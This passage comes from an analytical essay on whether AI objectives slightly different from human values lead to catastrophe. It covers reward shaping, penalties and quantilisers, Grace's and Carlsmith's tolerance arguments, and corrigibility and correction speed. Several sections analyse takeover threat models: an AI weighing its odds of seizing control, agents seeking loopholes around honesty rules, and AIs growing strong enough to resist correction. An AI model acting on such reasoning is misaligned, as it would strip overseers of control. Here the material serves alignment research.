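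Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) took a milder approach in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They transformed the reward for harmlessness but not the one for helpfulness. They doubled harmlessness scores below zero and replaced a score r above zero with log(r + 1), so that harm counted more and each further gain in harmlessness counted less. They trained one small language model with this change and another on the plain sum of the two rewards, then had a larger model compare their answers. Excluding ties, the larger model preferred the new version 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

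The combined reward is still a sum, however, so enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Removing the logarithm hardly changed the results. Removing the doubling made the model much less helpful, because it began to avoid answering. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the extra penalty for harm, which is closer to a change of weights than to complementarity.

Outside chatbots, *C-MORAL* (2026), a system for designing molecules, replaces the average of several chemical properties with their geometric mean or a smooth version of the minimum, to keep the model from perfecting one property and sacrificing another. An average encourages this when the curve of possible trade-offs is straight, as in our example, or bends inwards. If the curve bulges outwards, like McClelland's quarter-circle, maximizing the average also produces a mixture.

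*Projection Optimization* (2025) allows for the whole range with a weighted p-norm, which is the same as the CES formula when rewards are positive. Setting p to 1 gives a weighted sum, and lower values make the rewards stronger complements. Designers therefore have the tools to build a non-additive objective, but these tools don't determine which value of p is right for human values. A learner that has seen only balanced cases would find it hard to estimate p.

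### Penalties and gentler optimisers

If the proxy is reliable only near familiar outcomes, the obvious remedy is to keep the agent near them. Suppose the first agent, whose proxy is 0.51x + 0.49y, starts from an even split, and we subtract a penalty of kd² from its score when it moves an amount d of resources from novelty to happiness. The move adds 0.02d to the score before the penalty, so the agent stops when d is 0.01/k.

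If k is 0.05, the agent moves 0.2 units and loses 2% of the value. If k is 0.02, it moves 0.5 units and loses 13%. If k is 0.01 or less, it moves everything and loses all the value. A weak penalty is enough here because the proxy gives happiness only slightly more weight, but nobody could work out how strong the penalty must be without knowing how wrong the proxy is.

The penalty prevents much more improvement when the familiar outcomes are poor. If the agent starts from the society with 0.2 units of happiness and 1.8 of novelty, a penalty with k = 0.05 lets it move only to 0.4 units of happiness and 1.6 of novelty. Value rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and stays there, although an even split would have a value of 1.

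Penalties of this kind are standard in language model training, where they discourage the model from moving far from the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model from reaching the region where the gold reward falls, but it did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the original model. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty limits the harm from a wrong objective without improving the objective.

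An agent can also stop short of the maximum. A quantiliser, which chooses at random from the options that score highest on the proxy, would do better than the maximiser here, though not by much if it is selective. If it weights every possible division of the 2 units equally, choosing from the top 1% gives an average true value of 0.13, and choosing from the top 10% gives 0.41. Choosing from the top half gives 0.79, the same as ignoring the proxy and choosing at random from all the divisions.

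The quantiliser becomes safe, however selective it is, if it considers only familiar futures, with between 0.9 and 1.1 units of each. Even the worst of those is worth 0.995. A maximiser restricted to the same futures would be just as safe. In this example, gentler optimisation achieves little by itself, and nearly all the protection comes from excluding futures without novelty.

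## Do human disagreement and shared control show that small differences are tolerable?

An agent that abandons novelty does so much damage partly because it controls everything and nobody stops it. People usually get by while sharing the world with others whose values differ from their own. Grace takes these differences as evidence that an AI's values could also differ a little from ours without disaster.

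### Human values as a region

If people still differ after long reflection, as Grace expects, human values occupy a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point. She argues that if an AI's values fall inside that region, a future controlled by that AI should be no worse for you, on average, than one controlled by another human.

Even one person's values may span a range, because the conclusions people reach after long reflection could depend on accidents, such as which books they read first. An AI with slightly wrong values might have exactly the values you would have reached if you had read the same books in a different order.

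Grace also gives a reason to think that learned values could fall inside the region. If people learn their values partly from examples, the differences between their values come from a process like machine learning and may be about as large as the errors in training. Engineers could probably make training more accurate than human learning if they cared to. But children who learn from the same examples also have very similar brains. An AI doesn't have a human brain, so its values might end up much further from ours even if it learns from the same examples.

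She adds in a note that the tolerable distance could be zero in some directions. People may disagree widely about how much novelty a good life needs, but hardly at all about whether anyone should be conscious to enjoy it. Their disagreement about novelty suggests that we can tolerate some error in the weight given to novelty, but not that we can tolerate leaving out consciousness.

Rule by an AI could also be no worse than rule by a stranger and still be a large loss, as Grace acknowledges. Suppose that without the AI, ten people with different values would each shape a tenth of the future, and that you value a future of your own design at 100 and anybody else's at 10. The shared future is then worth 10 + 9 = 19 to you. If an AI with typical human values takes everything, the future is worth 10 to you, so you lose almost half. If you instead value other people's futures at 90, the shared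 future is worth 91 and the AI's is worth 90, so you lose very little. Grace doesn't think we are obviously in the first situation, and says that anyone who believes we are should worry about more than AI.

### Would another person's future be any good?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that we may well be in the first situation if value is fragile. The usual theoretical case for fragility is extremal Goodhart, and nobody has said how similar two sets of values must be to escape it, so it seems to apply between two humans as well. An AI with roughly human values might be no worse than a human ruler only because both would create a poor future.

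Some of his friends would be content with a universe that repeats its best experience forever, or with one full of experience machines. Yudkowsky considers both futures almost worthless, so by his standards these friends are little better than paperclip maximisers, unless they would change their minds on reflection.

Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then go in opposite directions. Almost every moral system approves of charity and condemns stealing from the poor, because people designed them all to fit such judgments. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while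 negative utilitarians would empty it. Similarly, a proxy can match true value on familiar futures but differ from it on lopsided ones.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, which Grace wrote with two colleagues in 2024, treats the same variation as a reason to worry about AI. A utilitarian and a Christian may work together against poverty today. If AI gave them enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a radical loss. On this view, an AI that faithfully serves one person could be a catastrophe for most other people.

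AI Impacts mentions the counterargument that people might largely agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. It would also change Grace's argument, which relies on people continuing to disagree. If everyone's values converged on a single point, the region of values after reflection would shrink to that point and no longer show that any error is tolerable. A wide range of starting points might still lead there, but an AI would benefit only if it reflected in much the same way as people do.

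Carlsmith follows the case for fragility to an absurd conclusion. If every difference in values is fatal, you can't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself after you next read a book or fall in love. He neither accepts this conclusion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky. He thinks plenty of people, given complete control, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

If Carlsmith is right, the general case for fragility is wrong somewhere, at least about differences between people. It may exaggerate the harm from small differences of every kind, which would support the tolerance argument. Or people may have similarities that prevent this harm and that an AI would lack. Carlsmith points out that AIs differ from us psychologically much more than we differ from one another. No human has ever had complete control of the future, so we can't tell from history which explanation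 is correct.

### Do people get along because their values are similar?

Turner thinks ordinary life counts against the claim that imperfect values lead to ruin. People with different values mostly don't want to kill each other, and he thinks anyone who expects any imperfection to grow until nothing of value is left makes a false prediction about such people.

Limited power could explain much of this peace. Carlsmith notes that people have never all had the same utility function. They share some norms, but they also rely on checks and balances, incentives and hard limits on what anyone can do, so we seldom see how people would act as dictators.

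Grace cites incentives as a reason to expect tolerance. Even very bad people usually do little harm, because harming others isn't in their interest, so society can keep a wider range of values in line. She accepts that this range is probably narrower for more capable agents. She also points out that the usual argument for catastrophe would apply to corporations, which are powerful, pursue their own goals and haven't destroyed us. She acknowledges the reply that corporations consist of people, or aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous, whereas an AI might have none of those limitations.

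Turner gives an example with no limits on power. He believes that his brother cares about him in an imperfect, human way, and that a future with his brother as a superintelligent dictator would still contain a lot of value for Turner. If so, either his brother's concern is somehow perfect or imperfect concern can survive strong optimisation. Turner imagines Yudkowsky replying that people evolved to care about their relatives. Turner answers that this explains where the concern came from, but not why it would survive when other imperfect values supposedly don't.

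The evidence here is what Turner imagines he and his brother would do, and absolute power might change either of them. The example also involves more than a small difference in values. A brother who loves silence can still make sure that Turner has music, because he cares about what Turner wants. Carlsmith calls this kind of concern niceness and thinks it could prevent fragility fairly easily. Similar values without niceness are much less reassuring, since two complete egoists with identical tastes may still fight over every star because each wants it for himself.

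### Several agents with different values

Carlsmith doesn't think dividing power among several agents would be enough by itself, because a universe split among makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks is hardly better than one full of paperclips. He thinks agents with good values don't have to be in charge, but they need enough power to protect those values.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that if every newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us. They doubted that life would be better for anyone in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. That seems right about people, who can trade with one another. But Yudkowsky assumes AIs would be so much more powerful than people that we would have almost nothing to offer them in trade.

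Carlsmith has also looked for a reason why dividing control among several agents would help someone whose values none of them shares. He considers whether the agents would limit each other's most extreme projects, or whether something good would come from their having to deal with one another, but he doesn't find a convincing account of how either would work.

The answer partly depends on whether the value of the whole future is the sum of the values of its regions, which is a second kind of separability. This is separate from how happiness and novelty combine, since they could be complements within each galaxy even if the values of different galaxies add up. Turner notes that people often assume additivity across space and time without saying so when they imagine agents that want to tile the universe with something. He suggests that an AI that likes having diamonds around it need not care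 about diamonds in distant galaxies.

#### Two incomplete agents

Suppose again that there are 2 units of resources and that value is √(xy), where x is happiness and y is novelty. One agent wants only happiness, another wants only novelty, and each controls 1 unit. Either would create a worthless future if it controlled both units.

If only the totals matter, the two agents together produce 1 unit of happiness and 1 of novelty, and value reaches its maximum of √(1 × 1) = 1, because each agent supplies the good the other omits. If both goods have to be present in the same place, each agent's half of the universe is worth √(1 × 0) = 0, so the total is zero.

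Both assumptions are plausible for some goods. A civilisation with scientists on one planet and musicians on another may be richer for having both. But if nobody is present to enjoy a discovery, somebody being very happy in another galaxy doesn't make up for that.

The loss in the second case could be easy to avoid. If neither agent minds where its good is produced, each can spread its good evenly over the whole universe, which raises value from 0 to 1 without either agent losing anything. Grace gives a similar example in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, though the two people may still fight if there isn't enough energy for both projects. But agents that care about only one good have no reason of their own to arrange the mixture. Someone who cares about the mixture has to persuade them, and might gain an enormous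 amount with very little power.

#### Keeping a tenth

Suppose that an agent with the right values controls a tenth of the regions and the other agents produce nothing of value. If value adds up across regions, a tenth of the best possible value survives. Other ways of combining value across regions give very different results.

| How the value of regions combines | Share of the best value kept |
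|---|---|
| It adds up | 10% |
| It grows with the square root of the number of good regions | 32% |
| One good region is enough | 100% |
| Every region has to be good | 0% |

Additivity across regions therefore means that a good region keeps its value whatever happens elsewhere, but the total can still be bad. If each of the other regions is a fifth as bad as a good region is good, the total is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, which is worse than an empty universe.

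A small share of the resources achieves much more if the other agents get something right and value depends only on the total amounts of happiness and novelty. Suppose the others spend their 1.8 units entirely on happiness. The agent with the right values can then spend its 0.2 units on novelty, and value is √(1.8 × 0.2) = 0.6. With a tenth of the resources, it secures 60% of the possible value, because happiness and novelty are complements and it can supply the scarce one.

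Having a tenth of the weight in another agent's objective is less secure than controlling a tenth of the territory. In a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe, Carlsmith exempts an objective from the fragility claim if it gives "non-trivial weight" to something exactly right. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.9 to its own project and 0.1 to ours. If the benefits are linear in resources, it will put everything into its own project. We get a tenth only if returns diminish in the right way, for instance if the benefit from each project grows with the logarithm of the resources it receives. The exemption therefore requires diminishing returns as well as some weight on what we value.

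Dividing control among agents also does not protect anyone from a mistake they all share. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single moral flaw could ruin even a world that everyone approves of.

### Would an AI tolerate our values?

People usually ask whether we would like the future an AI creates. Carlsmith points out that fragility may also apply in the other direction, and the AI would find a future under human control almost worthless. Whether this matters depends on how easily the AI could take over.

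If an AI is certain that it can take over by a method it finds acceptable, it can have a motive to do so even if value isn't fragile. It might expect a future under human control to be worth 99% of its ideal, and take over to gain the last 1%. Even an AI with perfect values might do this, although we would presumably like what it did afterwards.

If takeover is risky, fragility makes a large difference to whether an AI has reason to attempt it. Suppose the AI values success at 100 and failure at 0. If it values a human future at 99, trying to take over is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it values a human future at 2, a chance above 2% is enough. People could therefore reduce the danger by making a future without a takeover better for the AI, for example by credibly promising to share power. Carlsmith thinks this could make conflict less likely whether or not value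 is fragile.

### Does a safe AI need nearly the right values?

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that strong optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a worthless future, but he denies that anyone has to build an AI whose goals could be optimised that strongly with good results. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a sovereign, because people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith would rather build what researchers call corrigible AIs, which follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. He thinks they can tolerate more error in their motivations.

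Carlsmith is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would destroy us. He quotes their claim that among many complicated preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always use more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but perhaps not a sufficient one, because the AI may have other motives that count against a takeover or may fear failure.

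In a comment that Carlsmith also quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely heavily on his old fragility thesis. He thinks current methods are too poor to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty and lacks only music. He expects parts of the objective to be roughly right on the training examples, but the outcomes that score highest to be far from what the designers wanted. The proxy 0.51x + 0.49y failed in much the same way. Variation among people doesn't answer this worry, because it is reassuring only if an AI's values fall within the range of human values.

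Carlsmith illustrates his own view with an AI that learns a slightly wrong concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". Schmonesty matches honesty throughout training and differs from it only in some unusual cases. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little. Suppose Bob and Sally agree about almost all everyday cases, and you trust Sally to be honest in a strange new situation. The small difference between their concepts isn't enough reason to expect Bob to lie there.

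He suspects that a concept can be less accurate if an agent uses it to rule out actions than if the agent tries to maximise it. Recognising a cat in a photograph takes less accuracy than producing the most cat-like picture possible. Similarly, an honest person refuses to lie and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, without looking for the most honest act. This tolerance argument concerns rules for action and assumes nothing about how dimensions of value combine.

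However, an agent with a goal may look for ways around its own rules. If it wants power and refuses to lie, it may try to get power without saying anything that it counts as a lie. Even a perfect concept of honesty wouldn't prevent this. Carlsmith regards this search for loopholes as one of the two main difficulties. The other is giving a rule the right weight, since the AI will break a weak rule for a large enough gain, while a very strong one may make it too cautious to be useful. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways to take over and could help people make later systems safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligent AI to refuse power if it had strange drives.

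### Errors that people can correct

Corrigibility matters because it gives people time to correct an AI's mistakes. Grace suggested in 2019 that if AI gains power gradually, what matters is how fast its influence grows compared with how fast people make those corrections.

Suppose an AI starts with 1% of all influence over the world, and people halve the remaining error in its values every year. If its influence doubles every two years, it reaches 100% after about 13 years, when the error is a ten-thousandth of its original size. If its influence doubles every six months, it reaches 100% after just over three years, when a tenth of the error remains. The final error is a thousand times larger in the second case, though the original error and the rate of correction are the same.

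The calculation assumes that people notice the error and can still change the AI after it becomes powerful. Another commenter on Grace's 2019 post suggested an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask permission before doing anything irreversible. People could then still correct it after a sudden takeover. If the AI didn't respect that wish, they would have to finish correcting it before it was strong enough to resist.

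The size of an error can matter less than how long it lasts. Suppose the future consists of 1,000 equally important years, and its total value is the sum of theirs. An AI whose values omit novelty makes every year worthless until people correct it. If they correct it after ten years, the loss is 1% of the total. A misweighting that reduces each year's value by 2% loses 2% of the total if nobody ever corrects it.

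This result depends on additivity across time and on the bad years not harming the later ones. If the AI has killed everyone by the tenth year, nobody is left to correct it. The AI might also have changed people so that they no longer miss novelty, like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom.

People have often lived with flawed institutions and with neighbours whose values they dislike, but nearly always in situations where they could still change something. A government that neglects the arts for four years may do little lasting harm, but the same policy could be a disaster if no later government could reverse it.
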